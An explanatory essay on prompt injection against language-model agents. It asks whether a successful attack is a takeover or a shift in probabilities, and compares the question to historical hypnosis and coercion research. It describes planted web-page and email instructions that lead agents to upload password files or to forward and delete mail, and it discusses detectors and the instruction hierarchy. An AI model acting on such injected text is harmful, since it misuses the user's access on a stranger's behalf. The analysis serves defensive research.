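# Is Prompt Injection a Takeover of an AI Agent or a Form of Influence?

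## What is prompt injection, and what rule does it break?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker gets the model to read text that makes it act against the instructions of the people entitled to direct it. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like read mail, browse the web or run code, because injected text can cause an agent to leak a password, for example. Security researchers have known about the flaw since 2022 but still have no complete fix. They also haven't agreed on what happens when an attack works. Some describe it as a seizure of control, and others as a kind of deception.

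### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The page's author has hidden a request in it, written as if by the user, to upload a file of passwords from the user's computer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports an experiment much like this.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the loop that such an agent runs in. A conversation is a list of messages. The first comes from the application's developer and names the tools the model may use, and the next is the user's request. The model then generates a message addressed to the browser tool. An ordinary program fetches the page and appends its text to the list as another message, and the model runs again on the longer list. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. In the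 example, the list after the fetch holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the whole web page, including the planted request. The outcome depends on the model's next message, which might be a summary or a command to upload the file.

Each message carries a role, a label that marks where the text came from: the system, the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. The application sets these labels, so someone who controls only a web page cannot relabel it as the user's. (Some attackers forge the markers inside the page's own text, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes, but that is imitation, and the real label stays where it was.)

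The labels have a limited effect because the model has only one input. Software turns the whole list into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the role labels become markers in that sequence. The model receives the system instructions, the user's question, the web page and its own earlier reasoning as what Ye and colleagues call "a single continuous stream of tokens".

From that stream the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the stream and repeats. An action such as "upload this file" is just a run of tokens, so its probability is a product. Write *c* for everything in the stream so far and *a₁ … aₙ* for the tokens of the action:

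P(action | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on *c*, which contains the web page. That dependence is fine, because a summary that did not depend on the page would be useless. The problem is the kind of effect the page has.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same agent on the same page may upload the file on one run but not on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wants. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The plain injection, which contained only a fake user command, succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time.

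A 2% chance of an accident might be safe, but an attacker with a 2% chance of success can try again. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give about an 87% chance of at least one success.

### The rule, and how models come by it

The planted request breaks a rule called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed it at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, arguing that language models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers. They gave the system message the highest privilege, followed by the user's message, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher privilege. It should treat tool outputs as information rather than commands.

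Wallace and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of never following instructions from lower-priority sources, because it would ruin the product. If a developer sets up a model to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should. They called such requests aligned, since they fit the purpose of the higher-priority instructions, and trained models to follow them. When a request was misaligned, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the request. For simplicity, they assumed that every instruction on a web page was misaligned.

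That assumption fails for agents that write software. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the conventions in the project's instruction files, and those files reach the model as tool output. OpenAI therefore gives tool outputs no authority by default but lets the user delegate some to them, even implicitly. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. The rule thus requires the model to judge what the user intends, and a filter that deleted every command from every web page and file would also delete instructions the user wants followed.

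Models learn the rule through training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a "trust-ordered policy" for resolving conflicts and built a set of exercises to teach it. Each exercise pairs a simple instruction from a trusted role with a message from a less trusted role meant to make the model violate it, and a short program checks whether the model's reply followed the trusted instruction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that this training raised a small GPT-5 model's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one benchmark of conflicts between developer and user. Models also learn some of the hierarchy without anyone intending it. *When Context Gets Root* points out that ordinary training conversations mostly show models doing what system messages tell them, which teaches the same ranking.

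A score of 0.91 is a large improvement, but the model still got some of the conflicts wrong. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The hierarchy describes how a model should behave, and experiments have to establish how closely a model follows it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack is older than the rule. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was given a sentence to translate, the sentence contained an order to print something else, and GPT-3 printed it. Adding a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI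 Security Meetup* (2025), Willison noted that naming the flaw was not the same as discovering it.

In Goodside's examples, the hostile text was in the input that the application had asked for. An injection is direct when the person using the application supplies the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in material that the model retrieves, such as a search result or an email. The user may be the victim of an indirect injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed, among other things, that text hidden from a person reading a web page could affect the Bing chatbot when that person had it open beside the page. The web-page summary is an indirect injection, and so are most of the attacks that worry people who build agents.

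Greshake and colleagues also supplied much of the vocabulary. They wrote that retrieved text could act as "arbitrary code" and could lead to "remote control" and "full compromise" of the model. These terms come from computer intrusion, where an attacker who gets in actually controls the machine.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak targets safety behaviour that a developer has trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a crime. It need not conflict with any instruction in the conversation or involve a third party. Prompt injection depends on an application that mixes text from trusted and untrusted people. The two categories can overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role.

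### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. If a form asks for a name, an attacker can type a quotation mark that ends the name early, followed by a new command, and the database will run it. The root problem is the same as in Goodside's translation examples because a trusted instruction and a stranger's text are in the same string.

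Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Whatever the text contains, the database uses it only to fill the blank. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but within days he admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no reliable way to beat the attack. By April 2023 he had concluded that the two-slot design was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models of the time. He later remarked that 99% is a failing grade in application security, and that if database defences worked only that often, everyone's bank account would have been emptied decades ago.

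The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, gives the fullest explanation of why the cure for SQL injection fails against prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in December 2025 that a database processes instructions and data in inherently different ways. It carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a defence can enforce a difference that already exists. Inside a language model, on his account, "there is only ever 'next token'". For example, a recruiter's system may give the model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself, which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. The model processes both the instruction and the CV as text from which to predict more text.

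Role labels supply only part of the missing separation. A parameterised query labels the visitor's text as a value and also leaves the database no way to run that value as a command. Role labels do only the labelling. Training makes the model less likely to act on text with a tool label, but the model can still do so. David C makes a similar point about defences in general, which overlay the distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. This claim is about current language models and does not rule out a later design with two separate channels.

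### The confusable deputy

David C suggests dropping the analogy with code and thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

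Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and a special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The fault was that the compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

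An agent is in much the same position as that compiler. It has the user's access to mail and files, and it processes text from people who don't. When it uploads the passwords, it uses the user's authority to do what a stranger asked. David C argues that the agent is *inherently* confusable because no remedy like Hardy's removes the risk from the model itself. This is probably because the compiler's two kinds of request were separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The agent chooses its next action based on all the text in front of it, and an upload command doesn't record whose words led to it. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the chance and impact of an attack, to assume that at worst an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

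Calling what happened in Hardy's story a "hijack" would also miss that the compiler ran the same code for the user who destroyed the billing file as for everyone else. The harm came from the input that user gave it.

When an injected agent uploads the file, it may have stopped working for the user and started working for whoever wrote the page. Or it may be doing what it does on every run, turning a stream of text into a next action, with the planted text making one action more likely. The words used to describe injection differ, but they aren't evidence for either account. Describing it as remote control suggests that the agent now works for someone else, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says more mildly that a third party "misleads" the model, much as a scam email misleads a person.

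People who run AI agents need to know soon whether prompt injection is a takeover or a form of influence. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to break them. If prompt injection is a takeover, control passes to the attacker at some moment, and a defender can try to detect that moment and stop the agent. If the planted text only makes a dangerous action more likely, there may be no such moment, and a defender who spends the budget looking for one will have less left for making the action rarer and less harmful.

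## How do the hijack and influence accounts differ in what they predict?

Researchers who build defences against prompt injection have stated the hijack account most clearly, because some of their detectors rely on it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim. It says that a successful injection causes a "state collapse", after which the agent's next action is conditionally independent of the user's task and depends mainly on what the tools have returned. Once you know the tool outputs, knowing the user's task does not help you predict what the agent will do. If the injection told the agent to upload passwords, it would do so whether the user had asked for a summary or a flight.

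*AgentSentry* (2026) places the "takeover" at or immediately after the moment the agent first reads a contaminated tool result in most attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) makes the milder claim that the injected content becomes "a decisive cause" of the next action, a role the user's instruction normally has.

According to the influence account, an agent's next action always depends on everything in its input, and injected text affects that action in the same way as the rest of the input. Despite its title, *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) defines an attack this way. Attacker-controlled text replaces one input with another, which shifts the probabilities of the available actions. The definition counts a shift even when the agent chooses the same action as before. In the strongest version of the account, the contributions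 of separate pieces of text add up, on a scale described below. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) fitted a formula of this kind to language models' answers, with one number for each piece of text in the prompt. The account is appealing because it explains both successful and failed injections without needing a special event for the successful ones.

People often mix the two accounts. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance shift" from the user's request to the untrusted text, which sounds like a takeover. On the same page, it describes injection as reshaping the agent's action probabilities, which sounds like influence.

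### Two formulas and an example

This reference introduces these formulas to make the two accounts precise. None of the researchers above proposed them as rival theories of injection, and both are much simpler than any real agent.

For the hijack account, let *h* be the probability that the injected text switches the agent to the attacker's policy. Then the probability *p* of the target action, the one the attacker wants, is

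p = h × p(attacker) + (1 − h) × p(normal)

Here p(attacker) is the probability of the action after a switch, and p(normal) is its probability without one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture of the same form for a more general purpose, treating a model's output as a blend of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component.

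The influence formula needs log-odds. The odds of an action are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. An action with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, one at 1% has about −4.6, and one at 0.001% has about −11.5. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so influences on them cannot simply add up, but log-odds have no such limits. If the injected text adds an amount *w*, then

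log-odds(p) = log-odds(p(normal)) + w

Adding *w* to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *w*, which is about 20 when *w* = 3.

Suppose an attacker could target either of two actions. Without any injection, the agent would forward a document to a colleague 1% of the time and upload the user's passwords 0.001% of the time. Suppose also that w = 3 in the influence account, and that h = 0.16 and p(attacker) = 1 in the hijack account, meaning the agent obeys fully after the switch.

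| Target action | Normal probability | Influence, w = 3 | Hijack, h = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a document | 1% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Upload passwords | 0.001% | about 0.02% | about 16% |

The two accounts agree on the first action, but their predictions for the second, the password upload, differ by a factor of about 800. They differ because the effect of influence depends on what the agent was already inclined to do, while the effect of a takeover does not. For influence alone to raise the probability of the upload to 17%, the injected text would have to multiply the odds by about 20,000.

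The two accounts make different predictions only if *w* and *h* each stay roughly the same when nothing in the text changes but the action it names. If *w* may take a different value for every action, the influence formula fits any result. The hijack formula is just as flexible if *h* may fall when the attacker asks for something outrageous, or if a hijacked agent may still refuse some orders. The assumption that *w* and *h* stay roughly the same is probably not exactly true for any real agent, but it is a reasonable place to start, because a defender of either account who gives it up has to say what replaces it.

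### Five tests

**Prior inclination.** A researcher could turn the example above into an experiment by measuring how likely each of many actions is on a clean page, then planting the same text with a different action named each time. Under the influence account, the text shifts every action's log-odds by the same amount, and rare actions stay rare. Under the hijack account, the success rate never falls below about *h*, however unlikely the action was on the clean page. An action with a probability of 0.02% turns up only about once in 5,000 runs, so it is much easier to read the probabilities directly, which generally requires models whose internals are open to researchers.

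**Survival of the user's task.** On the hijack account, the user's request should stop affecting what the agent does. Whether the agent still finishes the user's task is weak evidence of this. In one attack that *AgentSentry* traces, the planted text directs the agent to read and forward the user's email, delete the sent message and then resume the scheduling task, so a completely obedient hijacked agent would also finish the user's work. Zhu and colleagues also saw agents do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards.

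A better test is to change the user's request while keeping the injected text. Zhu and colleagues' detector does something similar. It reruns the agent with the same tool outputs but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. A match shows that the tool outputs are enough to produce the action, but not that the user's request has lost its effect, because a large *w* would produce the action with or without that request. The influence account predicts that the user's words keep adding their usual amount to the log-odds during an attack, while the hijack account predicts that they add nothing after the switch.

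Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They delete the user's request, then each tool result in turn, and record how far the log-probability of the agent's chosen action falls. In ordinary runs, the user's request has the largest effect. In successful attacks, the injected text has the largest effect, and deleting the user's request often makes almost no difference. Both accounts predict this near-zero effect, because the action measured in these runs is the attacker's, which the user's request never supported. The result is therefore not strong evidence of a takeover. Measuring how much the user's request still supports the user's own task while the injected text is present would better distinguish the two accounts.

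Weak dependence on the user's words does not prove that anyone has taken over an agent. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the transfer should depend on text from a tool. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases that moved one required value from the user's message to a legitimate tool result, while keeping the action and the user's permission the same. A score modelled on Kim and colleagues' moved toward "attack" in all 24. On average, it moved farther than when the researchers replaced the action with one the user had not authorised.

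The two accounts predict different effects when two separate cues are combined. Suppose that each cue, planted alone, raises the probability of an action from 1% to about 4.3%. Under the influence account, each cue adds w = 1.5 to the log-odds, so the two together add 3 and raise the probability to about 17%. Under the hijack account, if each cue has a separate chance *h* of tripping a switch, *h* is about 0.034. The chance that at least one cue trips the switch is then about 0.066, and the probability of the action rises only to about 7.5%.

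There is a standard way to measure departures from simple addition. Write *v* for the log-odds of the action. For two cues, the interaction is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is zero if the cues add exactly. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated it and its equivalents for larger groups of cues by scoring all 256 combinations of eight pieces of context.

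Even a model with no switch may fail this test, because the weight of a text can depend on where it appears. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used 1,080 scenarios that AI agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. Each contained instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, such as five different ways of capitalising the same name. The instructions came from up to five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. The researchers asked whether results from two-way conflicts could predict those from three-way and five-way ones. They could if every source had a fixed strength, because the odds between two options would then not depend on which other options were present (Luce's choice axiom).

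Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models, most of them both with and without visible reasoning, for a total of 26 settings. Giving each source its own fixed strength improved the forecasts in 15 settings, while accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the line stating the task improved them in all 26. This counts against the simplest influence formula, in which a text has the same *w* wherever it appears, but it doesn't support the takeover account, because nothing in the result suggests that the models had stopped weighing the other instructions.

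The two accounts make different predictions about text that contains no command. In the hijack account, such text has an *h* of zero and the target action keeps its normal probability, because an agent cannot start obeying an attacker who has not asked for anything. In the influence account, a command is just one kind of text that can raise the log-odds of the action, and an irrelevant list might raise them too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler report that changing which animals such a list names can reverse a model's answer to an unrelated question. A result like this refutes the claim that only commands can change a model's behavior. It leaves open how commands do so, because the same model could be influenced slightly by other text and still switch to obeying an attacker when it reads a command.

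**Spread of outcomes over repeated runs.** This test depends on what *h* means. It could be the chance that the attack works on each run, or it could be the share of cases in which the attack works, with a given text either always or never taking over a given agent on a given task.

If 100 cases are each run 20 times and the attack has a 17% chance of success on every run, it will succeed between one and seven times in about 96 of the cases. If the case instead determines whether a takeover happens, the attack will succeed every time in about 16 cases and hardly ever in the other 84. The average success rate is nearly the same for both. Success rates clustered near 0% and 100% would therefore fit a takeover determined by the case, while intermediate rates would fit either influence or a takeover that happens by chance on each run. Chance takeovers could be distinguished from influence because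 the runs in which the agent uploads the file should also be the runs in which it ignores the user on other points.

Some of the variation may be noise. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a model turns vague words such as "slightly" into numbers, and 4 of 10 words produced more than one number over 30 runs at that setting.

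### Why success rates cannot decide

Most experiments on injection report an attack success rate, and a single rate fits both accounts. A rise from 1% to 17% could come from influence with w = 3 or from hijacking with h = 0.16. Plotting success against the strength of the attack doesn't reliably settle the matter either, because we can't safely infer a takeover from a sudden jump or influence from a smooth climb.

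A small nudge can make the success rate jump, because many systems take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. The outcome then depends on the decision margin, which Wu and Lim define as the probability of the safe action minus that of the target action. Suppose an agent has only two options, with the safe one at 52% and the target at 48%. The margin is 4 points, and the agent takes the safe action every time. A nudge of w = 0.2 raises the target to 53%, and the agent now takes the target action every time. The success rate goes from 0 to 100%, though the underlying probability moved by only 5 points. The same nudge raises an action at 1% to about 1.2%, and an experimenter who records only the chosen action sees no change.

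*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this mechanism in the debate over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. If a score *z* rises smoothly with model size, but a benchmark records only whether *z* exceeds a threshold, the recorded ability jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold.

Conversely, a smooth rise in the average success rate can make an attack seem to work by degrees when each case actually jumps from failure to success. Suppose each of 100 cases has its own threshold of attack strength, below which the attack always fails and above which it always works. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average success rate rises steadily by 10 percentage points for each unit of strength.

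Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this problem in real data. They made 80 versions of a small Qwen model, each time replacing part of it with different random values and retraining it, and gave every version a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up a tenth of the training data, one cluster of models scored near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The mean fell between the clusters and described neither. The split also appeared when they used a continuous measure of error instead of right-or-wrong marking, so the marking had not created it.

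These differences were between trained models, not between runs of a single agent, but the same method applies to a single agent. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter should record both the action taken and the log-odds of the target action, keep the cases separate, and run each case many times.

### The mixed account

A third possibility is that the injected text gradually raises some quantity inside the model, and the agent's behaviour changes only when that quantity crosses a threshold.

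Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this idea its best quantitative support. They filled a model's prompt with up to 128 questions, each answered in the manner of a particular persona, such as a psychopath. Then they measured how likely the model was to give that persona's answer to a new question. Their formula for the log-odds, leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, is

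log-odds = b + γN^(1 − α)

Here *b* is the model's starting inclination, *N* is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α lets each further example count for less than the one before. The formula has no sudden jumps, but if a model starts out strongly disinclined, the probability stays near zero over many examples, climbs steeply around the point where the log-odds reach 0, and then levels off. The researchers could predict where this crossover would come, and the predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.97.

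This shows that a gradual sum can produce what looks like a sudden change of character. It is weaker evidence about injection than it may appear, because the model was answering yes-or-no questions and no one was attacking it through a tool. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their formula to averages over many prompts, and an average can be smooth when the individual cases are not, as the 100 cases above show.

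The mixed account comes in two versions, which differ in what the threshold applies to. In one, it applies only to the action, so the account is the influence formula plus a rule that the agent takes the most probable option. The agent never switches to working for the attacker. It uploads the file because that action was slightly more probable than the alternatives, and it may well still write the summary.

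Alternatively, the threshold may apply to whose instructions the agent follows. Then *h* in the hijack formula varies, and each cue adds to its log-odds. Wolf and colleagues use a model of this type, in which the prompt changes the weights of two components, one of them ill-behaved. Under certain assumptions about how distinct the components are, they prove that if the ill-behaved one has any weight, some prompt will make it dominate.

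The tests can distinguish two versions of the threshold. In both, cues add up, and text without a command can contribute. If the threshold applies only to the action, getting the agent to upload a password remains much harder than getting it to forward a document, and the user's request still matters after the agent acts. If the threshold applies to whose instructions the agent follows, its original reluctance to upload passwords protects the user only until it switches to following the injected instructions.

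## What did hypnosis research find about control and suggestion?

Doctors and psychologists were arguing about whether hypnosis takes over a person's will or only influences it long before language models existed. A hypnotist typically begins with an induction, which often asks the subject to relax and concentrate on the hypnotist's voice, and then gives suggestions. *Hypnosis and Will* (Heap, 2025) uses the example of a rising arm to explain how a suggestion differs from an order. If someone tells you to lift your arm and you do, you feel that you lifted it. A hypnotist instead tells you that your arm is becoming so light that it will rise from your lap, and if you respond, it seems to rise by itself.

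The feeling of having had no choice makes people suspect that the hypnotist is in control. But someone could feel this way because they really had no choice, or because they were mistaken about their own part in what happened. Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer (2024) report in *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* that researchers still do not agree on the mechanism.

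### Paris against Nancy

In the 1880s two French schools gave opposite answers. Jean-Martin Charcot, a neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, held that hypnosis was an abnormal condition of the nervous system, closely related to hysteria (then a common diagnosis for fits and paralyses with no visible cause). He described three stages, lethargy, catalepsy and somnambulism, and thought physical means could produce them. A letter from Paris, reprinted as *Recent Studies of Hypnotism* in 1887, describes a demonstration at the hospital in which someone pressed a "hypnotic point" on a patient's body to put her into lethargy, then lightly rubbed her forehead to move her into somnambulism.

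Hippolyte Bernheim, a professor of medicine at Nancy, held that suggestion produced all the effects of hypnosis. He thought Charcot's patients showed the three stages because they had picked up what the doctors expected. He reported that only one of his own subjects had ever displayed the stages perfectly, and that she had previously spent three years at the Salpêtrière.

The American philosopher Newbold clearly stated the Nancy view in *The Psychological Aspect of Hypnosis* (1894). Any idea that enters a person's mind has some tendency to produce the matching action. Normally we don't notice, because many other ideas compete with it and the person's sense of self holds it back. Hypnosis weakens that opposition, so the suggested idea has more effect. On this view, all normal people are suggestible, and hypnosis makes them more so.

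Newbold also reported that experts disagreed about the stages of hypnosis. Max Dessoir counted two, while Charcot and Auguste Forel each listed a different three. Ambroise Liébeault, the doctor whose work had inspired Bernheim, counted six, and Bernheim counted nine. This disagreement suggests that hypnosis has no natural stages, although some of it may have arisen because the observers were watching different patients. By the time Charcot died in 1893, most researchers had accepted the Nancy school's view of what hypnosis is.

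### Could a hypnotist make someone commit a crime?

*Antisocial behavior and hypnosis*, by the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962), describes an early dispute over whether hypnosis could make people commit crimes. Bernheim, in his early writings, described the hypnotised person as an automaton who complied with any suggestion. Jules Liégeois, a professor of law at Nancy, agreed, and argued that courts should punish whoever had made the criminal suggestion, as *The Medico-Legal Aspect of Hypnotism* reported in 1887. Charcot's school believed that hypnosis was a special condition, but he and his colleagues Pierre Janet and Georges Gilles de la Tourette replied that even deeply hypnotised people refused suggestions they disliked.

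Whether hypnosis is a special condition is a separate question from how much a hypnotist can get someone to do. The Nancy school thought that suggestion was an ordinary process but could make a person kill, while the Salpêtrière school thought that hypnosis was a special condition but left people able to refuse.

Liégeois and others tried to prove their case by staging crimes. They gave hypnotised people a rubber dagger and told them to stab someone, or gave them a sugar pill and said it was poison. Many subjects obeyed. The British doctor John Milne Bramwell objected that the acts were harmless, and that nobody had shown that the subjects believed otherwise. Janet told a story that supports Bramwell. A deeply hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière had carried out pretend stabbings and poisonings in front of magistrates. After the magistrates left, the students suggested to her that she was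 alone and should undress, and she woke up at once.

The Salpêtrière ran its own staged trials for a government committee, using paperwork. In one, Joseph Babinski told a hypnotised patient to make a will in his favour. She objected that she was too young to die and wanted to leave her property to her mother. She gave in after about ten minutes of persuasion, and a few days later she signed away everything she had, about thirty francs and some jewellery. She told the lawyers that she was acting of her own free will, but also that she was obliged to do it and could not say why. The letter from Paris concluded that such patients were not legally responsible. The trial does not support that conclusion, because a hospital patient might well give in to ten minutes of pressure from one of the hospital's doctors, and nobody tried the same thing on a patient who was awake.

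The dispute reached a murder trial in December 1890. Gabrielle Bompard had helped her lover, Michel Eyraud, kill a Paris bailiff and carry the body away in a trunk. Her defence argued that Eyraud had hypnotised her, and Liégeois testified on her behalf. Paul Brouardel, the Paris professor of legal medicine who had sat on the Salpêtrière committee, was among the doctors who testified against the idea. The court sentenced Eyraud to death and Bompard to twenty years of hard labour. The verdict is poor evidence about hypnosis, since the couple's relationship could explain her part in the murder without hypnosis.

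The Nancy view that hypnosis is only suggestion had won, but it left its supporters with an awkward problem. *Hypnotism and Crime*, an 1898 editorial in *The Hospital*, asked what would stop an immoral suggestion from working as well as a silly one if suggestion was strong enough to abolish pain. It also repeated the psychiatrist Charles Mercier's argument that a hypnotist could get round a person's morals by disguising the crime. Stage hypnotists made people eat tallow candles by telling them they were eating celery, and on this argument a hypnotist could make a butcher cut a child's throat by telling him it was a sheep.

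Mercier's butcher keeps his own will and morals, and kills because he has a false belief. He would be deceived without being taken over. Orne (1972) argued in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* that hypnosis cannot deceive anyone so completely, because hypnotised people always keep some awareness of their real surroundings. For example, a subject who cannot "see" a chair will still walk around it.

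### The snake and the acid

In the twentieth century psychologists replaced rubber daggers with things that could cause injury. In 1939 L. W. Rowland told two deeply hypnotised subjects that a live rattlesnake in a box was a coil of rope and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it and hit a pane of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two more subjects reached for the snake without being told it was rope. Another pair threw sulphuric acid at an assistant when Rowland asked them to. For comparison, Rowland asked 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake, and only one would go near the box.

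P. C. Young repeated the experiment with eight deeply hypnotised subjects, publishing the results in 1952. Seven would handle snakes and throw nitric acid, though they recoiled from the same acts when awake. These two experiments became the standard evidence that hypnosis can make people do dangerous things.

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, noticed that Rowland and Young had pressed their hypnotised subjects hard to comply but had not pressed the others in the same way. The difference in behaviour might have come from this pressure rather than from hypnosis.

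To find out, they repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with a new control group. They chose six people who could enter deep hypnosis and six who had shown no response to it in at least two long sessions. They told the unresponsive six, whom researchers call simulators, to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool an experienced hypnotist. Orne, the hypnotist, did not know who was pretending, so he could not treat the two groups differently.

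Each subject first took some harmless objects and reptiles out of a box. Then an assistant in thick gloves put in a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, and Orne asked the subject to pick it up. As in Rowland's experiment, invisible glass blocked the way. Next he dropped a copper coin into fuming nitric acid, let the subject watch it dissolve for about a minute, and asked them to take it out with a bare hand, with a basin of soapy water ready. Finally he secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour and asked the subject to throw it in the assistant's face.

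Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending, and varied whether the experimenter acted as if he expected them to agree.

| Group | Expected to comply? | What they attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | Yes | 5 of 6 attempted everything |
| Simulators | Yes | 6 of 6 attempted everything |
| Awake | Yes | 5 of 6 attempted both acid tasks, but 2 of those 5 refused the snake |
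| Awake | No | 3 of 6 reached for the snake, and 1 of 6 attempted each acid task |
| The five compliant hypnotised subjects, awake the next day | No | 2 of 5 attempted the snake and threw the acid, and 1 other took out the coin |

The sixth hypnotised subject had become upset at the sight of a harmless lizard, and the experiment stopped there.

Rowland's and Young's results held up, but their conclusion did not, because people who were only pretending to be hypnotised did everything that the hypnotised people did. Among those who were awake, one person in six put a hand in the acid in one group and five in six did in another, and the experimenter's manner appears to have made the difference. The groups are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Still, the gap is consistent with what Orne and Evans found when they informally asked faculty colleagues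 outside the experiment. None of them would do even the coin task, whatever the pressure.

### Why the simulators did not settle it

The simulators' compliance does not show that the hypnotised subjects were also pretending, because the two groups could have done the same things for different reasons. There were some signs that their reasons differed. The simulators appeared more hesitant about the snake and threw the acid more violently. The hypnotised subjects said afterwards that they had felt passive and not much concerned about the consequences.

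The experiment also doesn't show that hypnosis adds nothing to a hypnotist's power. If every simulator complies, hypnosis can't raise the rate any further. The experiment could test whether hypnosis was necessary for these acts, and it found that hypnosis wasn't. Orne and Evans said that nobody could conclude from it whether hypnosis can produce antisocial behaviour.

Compliance was so high because participants trusted the experimenters. In interviews, almost everyone who had attempted the tasks said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some thought that the snake had no venom left. Others assumed that the assistant would duck, and one thought that the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. They were right to trust the experimenters, who had arranged for nobody to get hurt.

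This is a problem for any experiment on coercion. Orne explained it with an imaginary capsule. Suppose an experimenter tells you the capsule contains deadly poison, then makes it clear that he really wants you to swallow it. No responsible scientist would poison a volunteer, so the more convincingly he insists, the surer you can be that it is harmless. Swallowing it therefore doesn't show that you agreed to die. A test of real coercion would need an act that the subject believes is truly harmful and that nobody has made safe, and asking for one would hardly be ethical.

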